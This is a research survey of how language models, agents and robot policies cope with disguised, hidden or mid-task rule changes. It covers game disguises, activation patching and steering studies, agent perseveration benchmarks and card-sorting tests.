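| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does. Claiming 2, 5 and 8 is the same as filling a diagonal.

A harder disguise adds 5 to every number and makes the target total 30. Another is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. The mildest disguise keeps the board but removes the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W.

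Each model played 100 games of every version against a perfect opponent. The table gives the percentage of each model's moves that were optimal, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Unnamed | Total of 15 | Total of 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
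| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |

Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises left performance largely unchanged. This is true of the three strongest models, but it is harder to support for Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which lost more than 20 points on the river story.

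The models used more tokens when the game was disguised. GPT-5.4, for example, wrote about 800 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,600 in the river story. Some of the extra tokens may have gone into translating the game back into its familiar form. The name "tic-tac-toe" appeared in summaries of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning for 98% of its moves in the river story, and in summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning for 71%.

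However, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite could play well without naming the game. In the version with a total of 30, it named tic-tac-toe for only 26% of its moves, but 99.1% of all its moves were optimal. In the river story, it named the game for 19% of its moves and played much worse. The naming percentages are minimums for how often the model recognized the game, because it may have recognized it without saying so.

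A model that recognizes disguised tic-tac-toe can play correctly using what it already knows about the game. If the tester instead kept the ordinary board and announced that three in a row loses, the same knowledge would lead the model to the wrong moves. A high score on a disguised game therefore shows that a model can recognize a familiar game in an unfamiliar form, but not that it can set aside a familiar strategy.

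One of the study's disguised versions of Nim comes closer to a conflict between stated and familiar rules. In the undisguised game, players take turns removing stones from piles, and whoever takes the last stone loses. In the "inverse" disguise, players instead add stones until the piles reach fixed sizes, and whoever adds the last stone loses. The best moves in the two versions correspond exactly. Of the three Nim disguises, this one lowered performance the most. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 98.0% to 91.7% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 100% to 95.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still played perfectly.

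Models that follow the rules can still play poorly. In undisguised Connect Four, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random but lost all ten against a moderately strong search program.

### Hidden rules that a model must infer

In the tests on language models so far, the prompt contained the rules. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) withheld them, so the models had to work them out from a short record of play.

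The chess version uses eight kinds of piece on a board between 8 and 15 squares wide. Four kinds move much as pieces do in ordinary chess, and four follow special rules invented for the study. For example, a piece might slide any distance in a straight line and then shift one square diagonally, so it could go from a1 to a4 and finish on b5. Many other rules would also allow that move, so a model has to compare several moves by the same piece. The study also covers poker, dice and blackjack. In the poker version, one special hand consists of five consecutive prime numbers.

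Most of the eight models identified over 90% of the normal rules. They did much worse on the special ones, which suggests they may have been matching the moves to rules they already knew. On one special chess rule, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were right 55–65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. The reasoning models also did worse than the others on special rules in the other three games.

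Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning can hurt performance, but the models they compare differ in more than reasoning. They compare DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max, both very large, with reasoning models that have 32 billion parameters, and Grok-2 with Grok-3-Mini, so size could explain some of the difference in results. Size is less of a concern in the comparison of GPT-4o with OpenAI's o3, but GPT-4o also judged whether each proposed rule matched the true one, and it may have favoured rules worded like its own. A fairer test would switch reasoning on and off in one model, as the study of altered puzzles did with Qwen3.

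The paper also offers a mathematical account of how reasoning goes wrong. It treats reasoning as a series of steps, each of which poses a smaller question, answers it and adjusts the model's current belief. If e is the distance between that belief and the truth, one step changes it as follows:

e_new = (1 − γα) × e_old − γε

Here α measures how well the smaller question is aimed, from −1 to 1, γ is the size of the adjustment, and ε is random error in the answer. If γ is 0.4 and there is no random error, each step with well-aimed questions (α = 0.5) multiplies the distance by 0.8, which reduces it to about a third after five steps, while each step with misleading questions (α = −0.5) multiplies it by 1.2, which makes it about two and a half times as large after five.

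A model that breaks a problem into smaller questions can fail in three ways: it can ask the wrong question, answer one wrongly, or stop at the wrong time. In the chess game, it might start by asking which standard piece a move resembles, and every later step would then build on that poor question.

The third kind of failure depends on a theorem in the paper that the expected error falls up to some ideal number of steps and then rises. The equation alone doesn't produce that pattern. If the steps are independent and equally good on average throughout, the expected squared error either moves steadily towards a fixed level or keeps growing. For reasoning to help at first and hurt later, the later steps have to be worse than the earlier ones. That may well happen when a model has found a good rule and keeps doubting it, but showing this would require evidence from the models' actual reasoning.

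Jin and colleagues also gave the models more structure for the three stages of posing questions, answering them and settling on a rule. This improved accuracy on the hidden rules without retraining, so at least some of the reasoning models' errors came from how they organized their reasoning.

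## How stated rules and stored defaults compete inside a model

When a model answers 100 to 27+62 in base nine, it may have worked out the default base-ten answer, 89, and then corrected it, or it may have used a different procedure from the start. Both get the same score, so researchers tell them apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A transformer computes these in a series of layers, each building on the one before, so researchers can check what the activations contain at each layer.

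One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the model's activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that extra training made the last digit of a sum easy to read inside a model with 1 billion parameters, but the model still had no general rule for adding numbers beyond its training range.

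The other method is to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can copy activations from one prompt's run into another's (patching), block the model from reading part of the prompt, or shift the activations in a chosen direction (steering).

### An ordinary sum with one added

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) presents good evidence that the default comes first and a correction follows. The prompts contain examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by the problem 3+3. The answer under the new rule is 7 and the default answer is 6. The prompt never states the rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

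With 16 examples, Google's Gemma-2 9B got 86% of these sums right. Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. One group of heads seems to detect that the answers in the examples differ from the expected ones. A second group carries that difference to the new question, and a third helps determine the final answer.

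The team then replaced the output of six heads in the second group with their output during ordinary addition. Accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. This suggests that the model works out the ordinary sum and adds 1 in its later layers. The account is incomplete because the heads they identified don't reproduce all of the model's behaviour.

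The same six heads also matter for addition in base eight, where a fixed correction isn't enough. The right adjustment to the base-ten sum depends on the units digits. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 100 problems of each kind, each with 32 worked examples:

| Units digits add up to | Example in base eight | Same sum in base ten | Correct answers | Base-ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16 = 76 | 76 | 93 | 93 |
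| 8 or 9 | 13+35 = 50 | 48 | 16 | 68 |
| 10 or more | 25+16 = 43 | 41 | 14 | 83 |

In the last two rows, 151 of the 170 errors (89%) were default answers. Most of the correct answers came from the first row, where no correction is needed. When the team replaced the six heads' output, the model gave the base-ten answer to all 300 problems. Gemma therefore seems to treat base eight as base ten with occasional corrections, which it often fails to make.

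Removing the default isn't always enough to produce the right answer. Wang's study of redefined words found that old associations persist even when models answer correctly. Wang also patched activations in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using prompts that swapped opposites, such as defining "small" as "big". The pat

ches came from a prompt that gave the same definition to a neutral word, and they replaced activations at three places (the defined word, its new meaning and the word's later appearance). The conflict between the old and new meanings had weakened the models' preference for the new one, and patching restored 92–106% of what was lost.

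When the activation for the new meaning came from a different test item, recovery fell in all 142 cases. The familiar answer still became less likely, but the correct answer's likelihood fell even more. However, the other item's definition usually contained a different word, so this may show only that the model needs the right word in that place.

### Choosing between the prompt and stored knowledge

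A model can also select its source before it has an answer. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1 8B statements such as "The capital of France is London" and asked for the capital, with an instruction either to rely on the statement or to ignore it. The team first trained the model on this task, and counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions.

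Patching the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from one source to the other, but the answer given in the prompt became likely only after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source first and then retrieve the answer, whereas Gemma seems to compute an ordinary sum and then change it.

Minder and colleagues also found a single direction in layer 16 that controls the choice. If h is the list of activations at the last token and u is a direction of length 1, the intervention is

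h_new = h − (u·h)u + cu

The first two terms remove the existing value along u, and the last term sets it to a chosen value c. Setting c to 6 makes the model use the prompt, and setting it to −6 makes it use stored knowledge. With this setting in place of the written instruction, the model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the version without the extra training, well above that version's score with written instructions. The team found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

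The direction is less useful for the kind of problem in a changed-rule test. It worked better when the prompt gave the whole answer, such as (5+1)/2 = 7, than when the prompt changed one step, such as 5+1 = 8, and left the model to work out that (5+1)/2 is 4. To follow a rule, a model has to apply it as well as rely on the prompt.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, a later study by Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), supports this distinction. The team compared activations with and without a passage that contradicts a known fact, and found a direction that can steer a model towards its stored knowledge or towards the passage. On one set of such conflicts, steering Gemma-2 9B towards stored knowledge raised its use of the stored answer from 32.8% to 80.9%, and steering it towards the passage raised its use of the passage's answer from 52.6% to 65.4%. But when the team applied the direction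 to two tests of following instructions, scores in four models rose by only 0.4 to 4.3 points. Those tests mostly cover format, length and required content, so they offer little evidence about rules that contradict a default.

Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no conflicting passage. Llama-3.1 8B answered every question in Lou and colleagues' selected sets correctly without steering, but only 81–98% of them with it.

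### Where a stated norm takes over

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a model's knowledge of social customs. In one example, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is to open it later, but the prompt says people open gifts immediately. The study marks a model wrong for following the prompt, which is the reverse of how a changed-rule test is scored.

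The researchers looked at cases that each model answered correctly when the prompt named only the country. After they added the false norm, Llama-3.1 8B gave the documented answer in 25.5% of those cases. Blocking the model from reading the norm raised this to 88.9%. The same block raised Gemma-3 12B's rate from 17.6% to 85.7%.

This shows that the stored answer remains available, which is unsurprising because blocking the norm in every layer is much like deleting it from the prompt. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama produced 73% of the full effect, which is more informative. Minder and colleagues could switch the source in almost the same layers, so two different methods point to the middle of the same model.

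How the prompt presented the norm also changed the result. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the documented custom despite the false norm:

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen-3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Stated without a source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

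Qwen looks much more resistant than the other models when the norm has no source, but not when a guide supports it. Notation had a similar effect on some models in the tests with swapped operators.

### Two games in one network

Researchers can't know everything these language models have learned in training. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) therefore trained small networks on games whose rules they knew completely. In Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A variant called NoMidFlip uses the same rule for legal moves, but only the discs at the two ends of the trapped line change colour.

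Each network had eight layers and learned from 40 million games, half from each of two variants. It saw only lists of moves, not the rules. Many openings are legal in both games but produce different boards, so the network had to predict moves when either game was possible.

Probes showed that the network represents the boards of the two games in much the same way. The directions for the same square in each game had a similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical) in the early and late layers. This shared format also affected play. When researchers edited the network's record of one game's board using the direction learned from the other game, its moves changed almost as much as with the direction learned from the same game.

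The model distinguishes the two games in layers 4 and 5. Part of layer 4 marks the squares on which the games would differ, and an attention head in layer 5 passes on which game seems to be in progress. Chawla and colleagues steered this pathway during openings that fitted both games, then measured the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of them. Without steering, 48% of that probability went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering in the other cut it to 1%. Steering a different head in layer 5 made no difference.

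Disabling the pathway barely affected the network's overall score. The probability it gave to legal moves fell from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability it gave to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%.

The network handled DelFlank, which differs more from Othello, in another way. In DelFlank, the discs start spread out, a player moves next to one of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear. Openings that fit both DelFlank and Othello quickly become rare, and of 20 million DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be ambiguous at move 10. During long ambiguous openings, probes in layer 5 read the ordinary Othello board with 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering worked in layers 2 and 3 but had essentially no effect in layer 5, so the network seems to select one game early instead of tracking both.

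So a transformer can use mostly the same computation for two sets of rules and separate them only where they conflict, or it can commit to one set early. Which of these happens seems to depend on how long both sets remain plausible. But these networks saw both games equally often, so neither game was a default, and they never had to follow a written rule. The results therefore show what a transformer can learn to do, but they don't establish what GPT-4 did with base nine.

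### Training on cases that differ in one condition

Training can change how a model responds to rules, but it is hard to show what the model has learned. Rajput and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model that read the policy and each possible action together. It chose the right action every time in their tests of invented rules. The faster version, which processes actions separately, was right only 24% of the time when it had 17 actions to choose from.

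Training on pairs of situations that differed in one condition then produced the rise from 30% to 98.7% described earlier. The options always included the tempting but forbidden action. Continued training on unrelated data left the figure at 29%, so the rise came from the paired cases. The researchers don't call the result rule following because they lack a test that changes only the policy.

Training didn't improve accuracy on real rules, which is another reason for caution. On 36 short decisions with rules written by people, the trained version scored 50%, the same as before, while the version that read everything together scored 86%. Replacing some of the invented cases with real privacy-policy questions didn't help either, and accuracy on contract questions fell from 87.0% to 77.7%.

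Arif and colleagues found that the choice of training examples can make a model more or less likely to follow the prompt. Training Llama on correct answers about each country's customs improved its knowledge but made it accept false norms more often, reducing its resistance from 17.3% to 5.7%. Adding examples that corrected a false norm raised resistance to 85.4%, and to 85.9% for countries absent from the training data. But the model also followed true norms less often, with accuracy falling from 93.3% to 86.9%. Training on such corrections might therefore make a model worse at following a deliberately changed rule.

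A model can also lose a rule during training. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) followed a network with 11.5 million parameters as it learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", although "he" was more common in its training text. It got 94% of such cases right by step 925 and almost none by steps 3,500 to 4,400, while still scoring 100% when the name called for "he". The relevant examples were still in the training data, so the more common "he" had displaced the rule.

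### How far the results carry over

The general patterns seem to carry over between models better than the specific parts of the network involved. Ye and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and, less clearly, Mistral 7B. Lou and colleagues could also steer most of the larger models they tried. But in Arif and colleagues' study, blocking eight heads produced nearly the whole mid-layer effect in Llama and only about a fifth of it in Gemma.

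*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested nine models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on prompts that correct an earlier statement, such as by moving a meeting from Thursday to Monday. In eight of them, the old day still influenced the prediction. Its probability relative to the correct day was roughly 2 to 10 times as high as in a control prompt. Both statements were in the same prompt, so this result doesn't show how strongly a default from training would persist.

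None of these studies examined the strongest commercial models of 2026. Outside researchers generally can't access those models' activations. Most of the studies looked at short answers. A reasoning model can write down a default answer, check it and replace it, as the small DeepSeek model did with its base-seven sum. An experiment that examines only the activations just before the final answer would miss that correction.

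## Agents whose rules change during a task

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, taking an action, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Its rules can change during the task, with or without an announcement. For example, a shop might tell an agent handling a return that the refund period is now shorter, or a tool the agent relies on might stop working without notice.

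An announced change resembles the one-prompt tests, because a stated rule conflicts with what the model would otherwise do. A model that keeps adding in base ten when a single prompt asks for base nine will probably do the same in the middle of a longer task. Success on a single prompt is weaker evidence of success in a longer task, because an agent also sees a record of its own earlier actions, which followed the old rule. If the change is unannounced, the agent must first notice it, an ability that tests with a stated rule don't measure.

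### How small lapses add up

If an agent follows the current rule with probability p on each step and its lapses are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a lapse is pⁿ. Over 100 steps, that chance is about 37% at 99% adherence per step, and would be about 82% at 99.8%, GPT-6 Astra's score on the Redefine task. Only steps where the old and new rules require different actions count, so if a 100-step task has ten of them, an agent with 99% adherence has about a 90% chance of finishing without a lapse.

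Real lapses may not be independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption, and finds that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong. Two agents could each follow the new rule on 99% of all steps but differ greatly in reliability. If one lapses at random, it completes 37% of its 100-step runs without a lapse. If the other follows the old rule throughout one run in every 100 and the new rule throughout the rest, it completes 99% of its runs without a lapse.

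A model can also become more likely to make errors when its context already contains some, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. The researchers read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% to 48% of those runs, though they warn that whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion. For an agent under a new rule, self-conditioning would mean that one relapse into the old rule makes another more likely.

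### A new task with an old history

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, isolated the effect of an agent's history on its next action. They took recorded runs from three simulated environments, for household chores, science experiments and online shopping, and replaced the task description at some point in each run, leaving everything else in place. They chose the new task so that the next recorded action would be wrong for it. If the next recorded action is to select a blue item, for example, the new task might be to select a red one. The old task no longer appears in the prompt, so a model that still selects blue is continuing the history instead of following the new task.

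The team tested seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning them on successful runs from the same environment. The table gives the percentage of responses that repeated the old action, first before fine-tuning and then after it, for four of the models:

| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 / 21.1 | 0.5 / 10.2 | 10.0 / 8.6 |
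| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 / 18.9 | 1.0 / 9.1 | 6.3 / 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 / 42.9 | 0.0 / 16.3 | 0.1 / 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 / 55.0 | 2.2 / 33.1 | 4.9 / 22.9 |

Perseveration, in which a model keeps following the old rule, rose during training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Some of the low starting figures may reflect poor formatting, because a response with no readable action counted as not repeating the old action. But perseveration also rose in 20 of the 21 combinations when the comparison starts after 20 rounds of training instead of before training.

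Liu and colleagues suggest that models pick up this habit from training on successful runs. In those runs the history always fits the task, so a model can predict the next action from the history without checking the task. Larger models had no clear advantage, but the team didn't run this test on any leading commercial model.

Perseveration still increased as Qwen3-8B trained on examples that restate the task before each action. In one case, the model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

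In another experiment, the team replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) acted anyway in 81% of responses in the household environment, 37% in the science one and 95% in the shopping one. In household tasks, it acted 99.7% of the time when the history suggested an obvious next step, but 29% of the time when there was still something to choose. These results show how readily a model can act from its history alone. They aren't evidence that the model would ignore a new rule, because nothing in the prompts contradicted the history, and an action such as opening a safe may be harmless under many goals.

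Some models treated their own past actions as evidence of what the user wanted. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the prompt gave no goal, but bought grey curtains it had selected earlier, reasoning "otherwise why click it?"

### Robots that get a new instruction

Robots offer a direct comparison between giving an instruction at the start and giving the same kind of instruction later. Yardımcı (2026), in *Heed*, tested two policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each controlled a simulated robot arm in a scene where it could do several tasks. Partway through one task, the instruction changed to another that was still possible. The switch came at 0.4 or 0.7 of the time the first task usually took, with 1,080 episodes for each:

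| Outcome | GR00T N1.7, switch at 0.4 | GR00T N1.7, switch at 0.7 | π0.5, switch at 0.4 | π0.5, switch at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed only the old task | 541 | 786 | 288 | 343 |
| Completed the new task | 60 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Completed neither | 479 | 258 | 783 | 728 |

After the earlier switch, GR00T completed only the new task in 40 episodes and finished the old task first in another 20. It could usually carry out such tasks, succeeding in 81 or 82 of 100 episodes when it had an instruction from the beginning. In a separate series of 360 episodes per switch time, GR00T completed only the new task in 123 episodes when the switch came at 0.1 of the usual time, but in no more than 15 when the switch came at 0.25 or later.

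The two policies failed in different ways. GR00T mostly carried on with the old task, while π0.5 usually finished neither the old task nor the new one. A success rate alone would not show this difference.

*Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) found an even sharper drop with two identical bowls. Two policies switched bowls in all 80 trials when the new instruction came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later. Just before the late change of instruction, the part of the policy that chooses actions still gave the instruction 92% as much attention as at the start, so a model can attend to an instruction without acting on it.

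The likely cause resembles the one Liu and colleagues propose for language agents. In training demonstrations, the instruction never changes, and once the arm is close to a bowl, the image alone is enough to predict the next movement. However, these policies don't reason in writing before they move, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a language agent would do.

### Rules revised in the middle of a conversation

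Language models seem to cope better when a user withdraws a rule. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, gave models a programming task and a series of messages that added requirements, each for one extra helper function. A later message withdrew one requirement. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs when there were two requirements, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included it in about 600 programs each.

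The small model's problem began as soon as the rule was withdrawn and didn't get worse over the next eight turns, which suggests it struggled to keep track of which rules were in force. But the models wrote only one program, at the end of the conversation, so they had no earlier programs to copy. A test in which the model had already written the function several times would be harder, and the strong models' perfect scores don't show how they would do on it.

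*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) describes how earlier output can override a new instruction. After a history full of logs in the data format JSON, a model went back to JSON even though its instructions now asked for a table. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) tested customer-service agents on 315 banking, retail and airline tasks in which the customer's goal changed during the conversation. Among the models tested, which are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fastest and Gemini 2.5 Flash lagged in banking.

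Adding a rule to an agent's instructions also has less effect when the context is long. Coding agents often read a file of standing instructions, and *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measures the effect of editing that file. Adding a rule raised compliance by 37 to 42 percentage points when the model gave a short answer, but by only 7 to 28 points in contexts of roughly 15,000 and 40,000 tokens. A developer who tests a revised rule on a short prompt may therefore overestimate its effect on an agent in the middle of a long job. Deleting a rule had about three quarters of the effect of adding one.

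### Sorting cards when the rule changes silently

Psychologists have studied unannounced rule changes since the 1940s with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Each card shows one to four copies of a shape in some colour. The participant matches it to one of four reference cards, and the experimenter says only whether the match is right. Suppose the participant learns by trial and error that the hidden rule is colour. After several correct matches, the rule changes to shape without warning. A participant who keeps sorting by colour is perseverating. The first such error is usually unavoidable, because nothing has yet revealed the change, so testers look at whether the errors continue.

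This is easier than inferring hidden chess rules from a record of play, since there are only a few possible rules and the participant gets feedback on every choice. Early results were still poor. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo got 25.1% right after a switch. Guessing among the four cards would give 25%, so that score alone can't show whether the model kept using the old rule or was guessing.

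Two studies seem to contradict each other. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reports that models can match people. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that models did much worse than people and hardly adapted to new rules.

In the first study, the rule changed after ten correct answers in a row, and the test ended after 64 cards. The table shows how many such runs each participant completed on average:

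| Participant | Text, direct answer | Text, step by step | Images, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Thirty people averaged 4.73. The models' scores followed a similar pattern when Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a task in classifying alien planetary systems. This result makes it less likely that the models had simply memorized the card test, though they could still have recognized its structure.

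de Langis and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and deliberately ruled out step-by-step reasoning, because people take the test under time pressure. The models got 27% to 44% of the cards right, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier research. Between 31% and 50% of their answers followed the previous rule, and this share didn't fall as they saw more cards under the new one. A model that chose among the three rules at random would follow the previous one about a third of the time, so the lower figures are weak evidence of perseveration and the higher ones are stronger.

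The two studies mostly agree where their test conditions match, since models that had to answer directly did badly in both. Only the first study let models reason. These results support the narrower claim that models of 2024 could detect and follow an unannounced rule change when they could reason through the feedback.

Newer results fit this reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five correct answers in a row completed a rule, and the score for that rule was five divided by the number of cards used, so someone who needed seven cards would score 0.71. Eleven people averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models could. The best models reached or exceeded the human range on text. Weaker models had trouble with images, where most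 of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or returned to one that the feedback had ruled out.

The card test still makes a rule change easier to detect than in ordinary work. De Langis and colleagues, for example, told the models that the rule would change several times. An agent booking meetings gets no such warning, and the change may be hidden among many other results.

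### Tools that silently stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, built a version of the card test from an agent's tools. The agent schedules meetings for 90 turns and has three equivalent groups of tools for finding a free time. Only one group works at any moment, and calls to the other two fail. The working group can change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65. At the later two points, Ye splits each run into several continuations, some of which keep the same group working as a control.

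For each period after a possible change, Ye calculates the share of calls that went to the working group, then multiplies the shares together. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in each of three periods scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. Ye also tried adding an instruction to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn.

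| Model (2026) | Score | Score with added instruction | Turns that missed a newly working group | The same, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The last two columns cover periods in which a group worked for the first time. They show that GPT-5.5's score of 0.14 understates its performance. It usually called the working group but also called others, which lowers the score without making the task fail. Without the added instruction, it successfully completed 69% to 100% of its turns, depending on the sequence of changes. Part of its rise to 0.86 came from obeying the instruction not to mix groups, which in itself raises the score. The fall from 18% to 0% is better evidence that the instruction helped it adapt.

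Other models' failures were more serious. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro settled on the first group and ignored two later changes. When its calls failed at turn 41, it noted "All failed" and proposed a meeting time taken from a time-zone tool. In another run, MiMo doubled its calls to the two groups it already used, never tried the third, and drafted an email saying no time was available.

A failure is perseveration only if the model had already formed a routine, so not all of these failures qualify. Ye checked whether each model had been sending at least 80% of its calls to the working group just before the second change. DeepSeek had done so in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10, and when these two later missed the new group, they nearly always returned to the old one. MiMo had done so in only two runs, so its main problem was finding a working routine.

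Clearer error messages made little difference in a small set of reruns. When Ye replaced the bare failure signal with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's score on one sequence of changes went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek's also barely moved. There were only five runs for GPT-5.5 and four for DeepSeek, but they suggest that the models needed guidance on how to respond to a failure more than help noticing it.

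### Tools that trade names

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, tested agents on 28 tools with meaningless names. 

Every tool keeps working, but some of them trade names between tasks. The agent has to discover by trial what each name does. After each task, seven of the names silently move to different tools. These are the percentages of 20 five-task episodes that each model completed:

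| Model | Names stay fixed | Names change | Calls to outdated names, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 90 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 90 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 35 | 2.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 55 | 25 | 3.67 |

The strongest models adapted but needed more actions to finish. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 194 actions per completed episode when the names changed, up from 116.

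Toh and colleagues point out a way to recover with fewer calls. Suppose X used to read files, Y listed them and Z tested connections. The agent calls X to read a file, but X now tests connections. Z used to do that, so the agent tries Z, which now lists files. Y used to do that, so the agent tries Y, which now reads files. When seven names change places, this method takes at most six extra calls, and an average of about four per task. The models generally searched more widely instead, and when allowed more reasoning, they mainly searched more.

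The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The method guarantees a quick recovery only if the agent has already identified every tool, and the two most closely examined models had used only about 21 or 22 of the 28 by the end of the first task. The results are good evidence of inefficient adaptation, but they don't show that these models can't adapt.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

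Restating the current rules is the cheapest remedy, and its form matters. Zhu compared several additions to the conversations with withdrawn requirements, using Qwen3-8B:

| Change to the prompt | Programs that still followed the withdrawn rule |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| An irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| A one-sentence note that the rule no longer applies | 8.7% |
| A one-sentence note with a positive replacement | 4.7% |
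| A single list of the current rules, in place of the conversation | 0% |

The evidence for the plain note is statistically borderline. The full list worked best, but it slightly lowered the overall score. It also raised the share of programs the checker couldn't read from 0.2% to 6%. In the card test by Haznitrama and colleagues, notes that restated the current position also tended to help models, but the gains fell just short of statistical significance.

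Restating a rule may not be enough when the agent's own actions conflict with it, as in the example of the phone in the drawer. Restarting the agent with the current rules and a short summary of progress would remove those actions from its context, but the summary has to be complete. *The Horizon Gap* warns that a summary written to preserve what the task needs can omit safety rules that haven't come up yet. Stored notes can also go out of date. With a persistent memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate in ScrambleToolBench rose from 35% to 60%, but it called outdated names slightly more often.

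Only indirect evidence supports giving a changed term a new name. Models usually handled unfamiliar operators better than familiar ones with swapped meanings, so a new refund policy might be safer under a new name than under the old one. But names also carry useful information. When Toh and colleagues replaced ordinary tool names and descriptions with meaningless ones, average completion across 15 models fell from 93% to 32%, even without later changes. A new name should therefore be descriptive and come with a definition, though none of these agent studies tested that directly.

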